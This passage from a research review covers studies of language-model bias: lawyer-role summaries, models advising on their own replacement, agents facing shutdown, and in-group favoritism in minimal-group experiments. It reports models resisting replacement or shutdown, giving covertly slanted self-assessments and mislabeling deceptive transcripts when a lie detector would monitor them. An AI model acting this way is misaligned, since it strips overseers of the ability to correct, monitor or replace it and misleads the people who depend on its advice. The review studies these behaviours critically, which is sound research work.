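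Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. These percentages are rough because they come from only five criminal cases. The readers may have been reacting to the arguments and rebuttals that the defense prompt asked for, which a count of included facts would not measure.

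The summaries written in a lawyer's role also left out more facts overall than those written as a judge or with no role. Lack of space doesn't explain this, since o1's defense summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role. An impartial person who relied on such a summary to settle a dispute could still decide without important facts.

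## Recommending for or against one's own replacement

When a company asks its AI system whether to replace that system, the system has a stake in the answer. In tests of this situation, most models were more likely to recommend keeping the current system when they were the current system than when they were the proposed replacement. The difference was often very large. It doesn't show that models want to survive, though, because the prompts assign them a side and sometimes invite them to argue for it.

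### The same upgrade from two sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini et al., 2026) tests how 23 models advise imaginary companies on 1,000 software upgrades. Each case lists two AI systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The new system has the higher average score, by up to five percentage points. Each model advises on every case twice with the same scores, once as the *deployed* system that the company already uses and once as the *candidate* that may replace it.

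In one case, the scores were:

| Test | Current system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GVC (coding) | 75.71 | 84.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 60.67 | 61.61 |
| DROP (reasoning) | 80.61 | 85.83 |

OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b recommended keeping the current system when it was assigned the role of that system. Its stated reason was that the replacement might not fit the company's safety, audit and regulatory frameworks as well, although the prompt mentioned none of these. When it was assigned the role of the candidate replacement, it recommended the upgrade for its "consistent, measurable improvements".

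The two answers can combine in four ways:

| As deployed | As candidate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Consistent: the improvement is too small to justify switching |
| Replace | Replace | Consistent: the improvement justifies switching |
| Keep | Replace | The model favors its own position both times |
| Replace | Keep | The model goes against its own position both times |

The *self-preservation rate* is the percentage of cases in the third row. Switching software costs money, so either consistent answer may be reasonable. An impartial model only has to require the same improvement from both positions.

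The rates ranged from 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. GPT-5.2's rate was 61.3%, three times GPT-5.1's. General ability made little difference, since Mistral Nemo came within a percentage point of Grok despite scoring 35% on a difficult science test where Grok scored 86%. Migliarini and colleagues write that most instruction-tuned models exceed 60%, but only five of the 23 models in their results do, and the median is 41.6%.

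### Subtracting the opposite reversal

A model that flipped a coin for each answer would produce each of the four combinations 25% of the time, so its self-preservation rate would be 25% even though it had no preference for its own position. A model that always said yes could get a similar score, because about half the questions ask whether to replace the current system and the rest ask whether to keep it. Migliarini and colleagues mention the coin-flip baseline but compare models' rates with 0%, arguing that models don't answer randomly.

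Subtracting the opposite reversal solves this problem:

net role effect = rate of [keep, replace] − rate of [replace, keep]

In each pair, the model gives the first answer in the role of the deployed system. For the coin-flipping model, the net role effect is 25 − 25 = 0.

The net role effect is also how much more often the model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system than when it is the candidate. As the deployed system, it recommends this in all the [keep, keep] and [keep, replace] cases. As the candidate, it does so in all the [keep, keep] and [replace, keep] cases. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels the [keep, keep] cases and leaves the net effect. The net effect is twice the average self-favoring from the example with two departments.

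Migliarini and colleagues report all four combinations for six models, which is enough to calculate the net effect. All figures are percentages of cases, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Model | Keep, keep | Replace, replace | Keep, replace | Replace, keep | Net role effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 0.0 | +77.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.8 | 22.5 | 76.6 | 0.1 | +76.5 |
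| Mistral Nemo | 4.2 | 19.1 | 75.9 | 0.8 | +75.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9 | 41.4 | 54.8 | 0.9 | +53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 2.5 | 63.3 | 33.2 | 1.0 | +32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 23.7 | −20.0 |

The correction hardly changes the first five results, because these models almost never argued against their own position twice. Random answers therefore explain very little of their behavior.

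Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest self-preservation rate of all 23 models, but it is not impartial, because it was less likely to recommend a system when it was assigned that system's role. It recommended keeping the current system in 10% of cases when it was that system and in 30% when it was the candidate. If the percentages cover all 1,000 cases, Sonnet reversed its answer against itself 237 times and in its own favor only 37 times, a difference far too large to be chance.

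Migliarini and colleagues report no significant role effect for Sonnet, but their regression also allows the role to change how strongly a model responds to the size of the improvement. That effect is significant for Sonnet, so the role coefficient alone doesn't describe its average behavior. In another test, with real scores and model names, Sonnet agreed to be replaced in 72–100% of trials for nearly every rival, including GPT-5, which has a lower score on the science test. The researchers suggest that Sonnet may be too deferential.

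The net effect is uncertain for several other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 have rates of 18.5% and 20.3%, which could come from inconsistent answers, a modest role effect or both. If a model's role has no influence and its two answers to a case are independent, its expected rate is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of recommending the current system. This is at most 25%, so a rate well above that is harder to explain without a role effect.

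### Small improvements, reasoning and framing

Self-preservation rates were highest when the new system was less than two points better on average. As deployed systems, many models dismissed these small improvements, citing switching costs or their own proven reliability. As candidates, most recommended themselves for any improvement, however small. When the improvement was larger, some deployed models recommended their replacement. We would expect this if models used the uncertainty in a close decision to favor their side, as people with a stake often do when they can choose among several fairness principles.

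The rates were also lower when the models reasoned more:

| Model | Less reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low or high setting | 69.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off or on | 85.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct or Thinking version | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The first two comparisons are the most useful because each uses a single model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B also differ in training, and the Thinking version's rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

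But reasoning doesn't guarantee a low rate. GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering and still reached 61.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 12.7% without reasoning. Migliarini and colleagues also note that a model that reasons for longer may just be better at working out which answer the test rewards. They checked for this by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. In a Llama-based model, the rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%.

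Adding a sentence to the prompt sometimes changed the rate as well. The next table gives the self-preservation rate in each case.

| Added information | Qwen3-30B Instruct (%) | Qwen3-30B Thinking (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 33.2 | 54.8 |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4 | 38.9 | 60.2 |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9 | 16.7 | 36.5 |
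| The system that loses will be shut down | 78.0 | 23.9 | 50.9 |

Migliarini and colleagues take the third row as evidence that models resist replacement when it would break their identity, and resist it less when the successor is a continuation of themselves. But a fine-tuned version of the same model should also be easier to install, so the added sentence weakens the deployed model's main argument. A model with no interest in its own identity could respond the same way.

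The last row fits poorly with the idea that models are trying to survive. An explicit threat of shutdown should make such a model more biased, but the rate barely rose for one model and fell for the other two. Many of the ordinary prompts already mention shutting down a system, though, so the threat may have added little.

A known security problem in the deployed system didn't reliably lower the self-preservation rate either. In another version of the test, the two systems were equally capable, but the deployed one wrote unsafe code more often. Compared with the original test, the rate fell in three of six models and rose in the other three. Gpt-oss-20b's rate dropped from 54.7% to 36.8%, while Qwen3-30B Instruct's rose slightly, to 78.4%. Explicit instructions to accept replacement lowered the rates much more.

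### What a neutral model recommends

A model that keeps an old system rather than switch for a small improvement may just be cautious about switching costs. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues had some of the models assess the same upgrades as neutral arbiters, with both systems described as third parties. The arbiters often preferred the old system when the improvement was small and switched to the new one as the improvement grew, so some of the deployed models' caution was reasonable.

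Most of it was not. The table shows how often four models recommended keeping the current system in each position.

| Model | As deployed (%) | As neutral arbiter (%, estimated) | As candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 80 | 25 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 77 | 14 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 36 | 27 | 4 |

The neutral figures are estimates based on how often the arbiter's answer matched the candidate's. Because the candidates nearly always recommended replacement, a match nearly always means that the arbiter recommended it too. Each estimate could be off by about the number in the last column.

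For the first three models, the deployed role has a larger effect than the candidate role. Qwen3-30B Instruct recommends keeping the current system about 63 points more often as the deployed system than as an arbiter, but only about 13 points less often as the candidate. For the Thinking version, the candidate role has the larger effect, at about 23 points compared with 9 for the deployed role. Migliarini and colleagues correctly describe the Thinking version's answers as close to neutral when it is the deployed system, but it still promotes itself when it is the candidate.

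The neutral prompts differ from the others in more than the role. Some include the phrase "from an objective standpoint" or describe the model as an external evaluator, and none has a system prompt. The order of the scores also changes with the role, with the old system's first for the deployed model and the new system's first for the candidate. Order alone is unlikely to produce a 77-point gap, but it may contribute.

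### A drive to persist or advocacy for a role

The neutral condition shows that the deployed role makes models more resistant to an upgrade, but not why. A model might be protecting itself, or it might be acting the way a spokesperson for the current system is expected to act.

Several details support the second explanation. The prompts tell the model that it is, say, a payroll chatbot, and give it invented scores. The same model then argues just as readily for the chatbot's replacement. Nothing happens to the actual model in either case, and a losing candidate only fails to get a new job. The "self" that the model favors is therefore its assigned position, which may have nothing to do with the real system.

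Some prompts also come close to asking for advocacy. Questions put to the deployed model include "Should we fight to retain it?" and whether the organization should "protect your system". Two of the system prompts tell the model to speak as the system described or in the first person. One published answer includes reasoning that the new system is better on all four tests, followed by "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." This reads like building a case for one side, and the final answer understates one of the differences.

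Most of the prompts don't tell the model to take sides, though, so a company that wanted to know which system is better would get bad advice.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, also found that models favor the identity they are assigned. In one task, a model matched positive and negative words with the names of two AI systems. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 94% of its matches favored GPT over Gemini. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, only 0.2% did. When it had no information about its identity, 53% of its matches favored GPT, which is close to chance. Models even favored "Kingo", an AI system that doesn't exist, when told it was their name.

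Lehr and colleagues argue that role-playing doesn't explain the preference. They gave models an identity and also told them to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference didn't change. This is good evidence that Gemini wasn't just choosing the role that the latest instruction described. But it doesn't show that Gemini wants to persist, because a learned habit of linking "you are" with praise would also produce the preference despite the extra instruction.

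A more direct test would separate the effect of being the deployed system from the effect of advocating for it. One prompt could make the model a consultant hired by the system's supplier, and another could tell the model that it is the deployed system but must act as a neutral arbiter. If the consultant resisted replacement as strongly as the deployed system did, advocacy would be enough to explain the result. Advocacy would be a much weaker explanation if the arbiter still protected itself.

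### Newer models that can act

The newest model in the role-reversal test is GPT-5.2. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up access to something, and the agent has tools to carry out the decision. The researchers counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent hesitated, objected, stalled or blocked the outcome the person needed, whatever its reason.

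Across 15 models, agents did this in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those the needed outcome didn't happen. The three newer models named above had the lowest rates, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, but Claude Haiku 5.5, also a newer model, reached 61%. In 43% of its self-preservation cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which could also be a sensible way to deal with a conflict of interest. These rates include mild protests and don't subtract what the same model does when it is in another position, so they are not comparable with those of Migliarini and colleagues.

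Four pairs of scenarios come closer to testing the effect of an assigned role. In each pair, the agent makes the same decision, but the decision's downside changes. The table shows how often agents resisted or distorted the decision.

| Decision | First version | Rate (%) | Second version | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent | 21 | It will monitor another agent or a person | 7 |
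| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24 | The score changes nothing | 5 |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes | 54 | It holds no such notes | 10 |
| List services to keep in a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go | 64 | The agent would go | 51 |

The transcript pair is the best evidence of self-favoring here. The agent is asked to label transcripts accurately and isn't invited to argue for itself, yet it mislabels deceptive ones three times as often when the detector will monitor it. The knowledge test is less informative because its second version doesn't threaten another system with deletion, and an agent might also answer wrongly to save another system.

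The other two pairs suggest that agents do not favor themselves. Agents were much more reluctant to delete their memory when a clinic needed the notes. They also protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Someone who saw only the second version, in which 51% of agents protected themselves, could easily mistake a general reluctance to remove services for a survival instinct.

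Other tests also suggest that the task often matters more to agents than survival. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in one test because it was trying to finish its assigned work, and stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found self-preservation or similar behavior in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the agent couldn't complete its task without such behavior.

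Agents' own fate does seem to matter in some cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which an agent resisted and the needed outcome didn't happen fell from 24% to 12%. Episodes in which agents gave their own fate as the reason fell from 10% to 3%, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. In the role-reversal test, by contrast, a threat of shutdown had no consistent effect. But even agents that respond to the threat of deletion could be playing a character who fears it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concludes that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain the results of two earlier studies of self-preservation.

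A company deciding whether to replace an agent takes a risk if it asks that agent. When agents in Zhang and colleagues' test had to evaluate themselves or advise on whether they should be kept, 65% of the self-preservation cases involved covert behavior, such as a biased report. Automatic checks of which tools the agents had used caught only about a quarter of the cases, because an agent can submit a slanted recommendation through the right tool.

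## Favoring an assigned group, with and without a cost

A model may also favor a group it belongs to, even if the group is only a name in the prompt and the model gains nothing by helping it. When models lose nothing by giving points away, many give most of them to their own group. The gap between groups shrinks when models can keep points for themselves, but widens again after they see members of their group favor each other. Some of the newest models divide the points almost evenly in either case.

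### Groups that mean nothing

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed the *minimal-group experiment*. Researchers sort people into groups at random or by a trivial preference, and each person divides points between two others, often one from each group. The person dividing the points receives none of them and knows only the recipients' groups. An impartial person would therefore have no reason to favor either recipient, but people tend to give more to their own group.

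Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran this experiment with 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two other students. In one set of options, the middle option gave both students 12 points, and each step to the left moved one point from the second student to the first. When the two students belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to the middle. When only the first student belonged to the agent's group, the average choice was almost three steps to the left, which gave that student about 15 points and the other about 9.

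The agents favored their own group even when this wasted points. In another set of options, the middle one gave both students nothing, and one two steps away gave one student 4 points but took 5 from the other. On average, the agents chose slightly further from the middle than that, in their own group's favor. The prompt always listed the agent's own group first, but this order is unlikely to explain the favoritism, because the agents didn't favor the first student when both came from the same group.

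### When agents can keep the points

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, as in the original with humans, the allocator loses nothing by favoring its own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when the allocator does lose something, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents running the same model form two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent also gets a log of what it gave, what it received and which group everyone was in.

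Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, again with ten points and two recipients. In the costless version, the agent gives all the points away and receives nothing. In the other version, it can keep as many as it likes, so giving points away leaves it with fewer. Chen measures favoritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other group, so an agent that gives 8 to its own group and 2 to the other has a favoritism of 6.

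Chen compares decisions that differ in only one respect:

- The *label effect* is the increase in favoritism when an agent with no history learns which group everyone belongs to.
- The *history effect* is the further increase when the agent can also see its log of the ten rounds.

The table shows both effects, in points out of ten, for ten of the models.

| Model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Can keep points: label effect | Can keep points: history effect |
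|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
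| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

The label alone led GPT-5.6 Terra to give nearly all ten points to its own group when it could not keep any for itself. Its label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25 when it could. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 when they could not keep points, and the effect fell by about 2 to 7 points in all twelve when they could. The history effect rose instead, reaching roughly 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models.

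GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favored their group in either version. Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies.

The exact figures depend on the prompt's wording. Across four versions, the effect of labels varied by 3 to 5 points when favoring the group had no cost. When the model could keep points, one rewording reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10, but the effect stayed above 2 with every wording in the nine stronger OpenAI models.

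### How much agents keep for themselves

When agents had no history and could keep points, they kept an average of 3.4 to 8.7 out of ten, depending on the model. With a history, all models except GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 nano kept no more than 2.8. Chen concludes that agents also learn a norm of generosity from the log.

This complicates the label and history effects, because an agent that gives away only three points cannot favor its group by more than three. Imagine an agent that always gives its own group three times as much as the other:

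| Situation | Keeps | Own group | Other group | Favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless, no history | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Can keep points, no history | 7 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Can keep points, with history | 1 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

When giving has a cost, this agent's label effect falls from 5 to 1.5, and its history effect is 3. Only the amount it keeps has changed, though both numbers could be mistaken for a change in how it treats the groups. The real agents' effects probably combine a change in how much they keep with a change in how they divide the points they give away.

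One of Chen's smaller tests changed the costless prompt to let agents keep points for themselves. Agents with no history kept about four, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. Chen describes the other six points as divided almost evenly, but a gap of 2.6 means that agents gave about 4.3 to their own group and 1.7 to the other. Deleting the statement that the agent receives nothing either way cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, although giving was still free.

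The sum of a model's label and history effects shows how much it favors its group after ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra's total was 10.0 in both versions, so it gave everything to its own group even when it could have kept the points. GPT-4.1's total was also about the same, at 6.1 when it couldn't keep points and 6.3 when it could. Being able to keep points lowered the total for some models, such as GPT-5.1, which fell from 10.0 to 6.5. But for several models, it reduced favoritism mainly when they had no history.

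Agents can also learn to keep more of their points. In a later experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. Agents running on thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models then kept eight or nine of their ten points instead of giving them to the other group.

### Histories that remove or reverse favoritism

To find out what agents take from their history, Chen replaced the real log with scripted ones. The agents could keep points, and the prompt didn't show the recipients' groups at the moment of decision, though the log did. The table shows favoritism after four of the scripts:

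- **Own side:** each group favors its own members.
- **Even:** everyone splits five and five.
- **Other side:** the agent's group favors the other group.
- **Mixed:** each group favors its own members, but the recipient from the agent's group was stingy to the agent and the recipient from the other group was generous.

| Model | Own side | Even | Other side | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
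| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models showed little or no favoritism after a history of even splits, and all of them favored the other group after a history of favoring it. In the mixed case, eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

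Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and conform to what they have seen its members do. Part of the favoritism probably has a simpler explanation, that the agents reward whoever has been generous to them, since most models went by the individual's record in the mixed case. This can't explain all of it, because thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favored their group by at least 4.5 points when the log contained only their own past allocations, not what they had received. Most models also favored strangers with their group's label who had never given them anything.

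These results also change how to interpret the models that split points evenly in the ordinary experiment. GPT-6 Astra did so from the start, so its log contained only even splits. But it strongly favored its group after reading a script in which others had done the same, which suggests that its even splits don't reflect a firm rule of impartiality. Opus 5.5 was more resistant, and followed its group much more when the group favored outsiders than when it favored insiders.

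Chen also ran a test that resembles moving a model from department A to department B. Agents spent ten rounds in one group before a scripted change to another, then divided points between two strangers, one from each group. Agents on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the new group, and those on Terra did so by 9.8 points. Favoritism toward strangers therefore depended on the model's current assignment.

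### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues also put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was all human. The favoritism disappeared. In all three sets of options, the average choice was close to the middle, as it was when both recipients came from the same group. The favoritism returned when the researchers undermined the agents' belief that the humans were real.

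Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of treating humans well, which applies only when the agent believes a human is present. An even split could also come from two biases that cancel out, one toward the agent's group and one toward humans. Testing a bystander from neither group could help separate these explanations. If the bystander gave more to the human than to the agent, a general preference for humans would be offsetting the agents' favoritism toward their own group.

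A different kind of experiment also suggests that models treat humans as an exception. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer. The first row covers trials without groups, and the other rows cover trials in which the model was told both the participants' group and its own.

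| Who gave the wrong answer | Adopted it (%) |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group | 13.3 |
| The model's own color group | 16.4 |
| The other color group | 4.2 |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4 |
| Humans | 11.8 |

The models heavily discounted answers from the other color group, but the difference between humans and participants with no group was not statistically significant. For the color groups, the models' distrust of the other group was about three times as strong as their extra trust in their own. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the group differences. But no points were at stake, so reasoning might not have the same effect when models divide resources.

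### Models that refuse to divide

Some models decline the task, which makes the remaining answers hard to interpret. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the minimal-group task to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The groups were based on either a preference for Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, as in the classic human experiment, or a coin flip with made-up group names. The prompt either named the psychological study or presented the task as routine, and some prompts included a one-sentence persona. The table shows how often the model refused.

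| Groups | Study named | No persona (%) | Agreeable persona (%) | Skeptical persona (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting preference | No | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Painting preference | Yes | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Coin flip | No | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Coin flip | Yes | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Bose almost missed this result because the software initially counted refusals as formatting errors. It checked for straight apostrophes, but the model had written curly ones.

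When the prompt named the study and gave the model either no persona or an agreeable one, the answers it did give favored its own group by 2.2 to 2.5 points out of ten for the painting groups and 1.3 to 1.5 for the coin-flip groups. Bose's benchmark for people is about 3.5. The model looks less biased than people, but its refusals make this uncertain.

Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 100, and its average favoritism in the other 76 answers is 2.3. If it would have split the points evenly in the cases it refused, its average across all 100 would be 1.7. If it would have given everything to its own group, the average would be 4.1, above the human benchmark. Comparisons between conditions have the same problem, because adding a persona may change the average just by changing which answers are missing. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding.

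### Labels for model families

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied labels naming the model behind each agent, information that real systems may reveal. They grouped 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the vote. In the other, they voted to remove members until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by supporting its own family.

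Agents formed factions that matched their family labels in all 24 setups where they could see those labels, and in none of the 12 setups without them. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them, so a Qwen model labeled Gemma tended to side with the other agents labeled Gemma. Color names also produced factions. Revealing the model families lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%, and the groups generated 55% more text to reach a decision.

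Agents that side with others who share their label aren't necessarily favoring their group. When an election has no right answer, agents have little basis for agreement, and a shared label is an obvious starting point. But factions also formed when agents elected a leader to answer difficult science questions, which gave them a better reason to prefer one candidate over another. Groups with visible labels gave the right answer about a tenth less often.

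Agents may also have a strategic reason to cooperate with similar models. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma are likely to make the same choice, one that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling agents they were similar could produce cooperation, although the effect varied greatly between models. This strategic reason can't explain favoritism in a minimal-group task, because the recipients make no choice.

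Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents but keeping them available to the software that assigns the work. This precaution takes little effort, whatever the reason for the factions.

### How much the missing cost explains

Chen argues that the large label effects in earlier work appear only because giving was free, and found no published minimal-group study of language models in which giving had a cost. Like Wang and colleagues, Chen tested GPT-4o mini, so the two results can be roughly compared. Wang and colleagues' split of about 15 to 9 is a favoritism of 2.4 on Chen's ten-point scale, close to the label effect of 2.72 that Chen measured when giving was free. Chen's effect fell to 1.53 when the model could keep points, so a cost would probably have weakened Wang and colleagues' result without removing it.

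Favoritism also depends on the model, since GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed no label effect even when giving was free. Cost also can't explain why GPT-4o mini favored its group over other agents but not over humans, because giving was free in both cases.

A small label effect can also have larger consequences than its size suggests. Chen assigns the groups arbitrarily, so in the first round only the labels systematically distinguish an agent's own group from the other. Any consistent favoritism in a real log must therefore have started with the labels. Agents then see that favoritism and continue it, and by the tenth round Chen counts most of the result as a history effect. The models with almost no label effect also developed almost no history effect unless they read a scripted log.

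*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) found a similar buildup in six small open-weight models. Twenty agents interacted over 500 turns, choosing actions such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticizing a partner, and the simulation updated their trust in each other based on those actions. Agents trusted both groups about equally when group labels were hidden, but came to trust their own group more when labels were visible, and the gap was still growing at the end.

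Lee also limited how often agents could cooperate or offer an alliance, and average bias was lower in all six models under this limit. This does not clearly support Chen's finding, because agents gained nothing by holding back, and the simulation replaced any cooperative action over the limit with a neutral one, which would reduce the bias automatically. Chen's is therefore the only one of these experiments in which an agent loses something by helping its group, and the loss is in points that exist only in the prompt.

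## What inside the model sets the split

A model could split $100 evenly, or give most of it to its own group, for at least four reasons. It may reproduce what people did in published experiments, or what a textbook recommends. It may follow a fairness norm it learned in training, such as splitting equally. It may imitate the character in the prompt, such as the head of department A, who would argue for that department. Or it may have a stable preference over payoffs, with fixed weights like those in the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

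All four explanations can account for the same answer in a single game, but their predictions differ when a researcher changes only the role, only the wording, or only how much the giver loses by giving.

| Explanation | New role | New wording, same payoffs | Giving costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Copies what people did in that role | Changes if the model no longer recognizes the game | Copies published results, if there are any |
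| Fairness norm | Same split from every position | Changes if the norm no longer seems to apply | Little change |
| Imitated character | Changes as that character would | Changes if the words suggest another character | Changes as that character would |
| Stable preference | Same weights, applied to the new position's payoffs | No change | Changes by an amount that earlier choices predict |

*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) traces the imitation account to two main sources. Andreas argued in 2022 that models trained on human text learn to model the people who wrote it, and that a prompt selects one of them. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play produces much of a chatbot's apparent pursuit of goals.

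Lehr and colleagues suggest a mixture of imitation and preference, in which a model links "me" with "good" but "me" has no firm meaning until the prompt provides an identity. This would explain why the same model recommends keeping an AI system when told it is that system and replacing it when told it is the competitor. Pure imitation would produce the same reversal. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher could assign a character with no reason to favor its side, such as a department head who thinks the department has too much money.

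### When the words change and the payoffs don't

A stable preference over payoffs is the easiest of the four to test, because rewording a game shouldn't affect it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tests this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

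Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, answering with one word. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Name removed | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Name removed, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
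| Same, with "Circle" and "Square" as the choices | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The models' choices don't fit a stable preference over payoffs. The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the prompt used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", but less often when those words were removed. The smallest model defected almost every time when the prompt named the game but much less often when it didn't, so it seems to have been recalling the textbook answer.

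These models are from 2024, and the game doesn't involve dividing anything. The larger models mostly defected in the named version when they reasoned step by step, so newer models that reason by default may depend less on the labels. But in Dong and colleagues' test, reasoning did not make models' choices in the dictator game more consistent across wordings.

Estimated risk preferences also change with the prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, although all twelve models they tested were risk-averse and avoided clearly worse options. Payoffs still matter, since a veto raised several models' offers and a cost reduced favoritism in many. But if wording can change the weights, those estimated from one prompt don't reliably predict those for another.

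Recall can't be the whole explanation either, though language models do recognize experiments. Many of those that Cook and colleagues tested on a job-search problem from economics immediately identified the published economic model behind it. But in Bose's group experiment, naming the study raised refusals for one kind of group and lowered them for the other.

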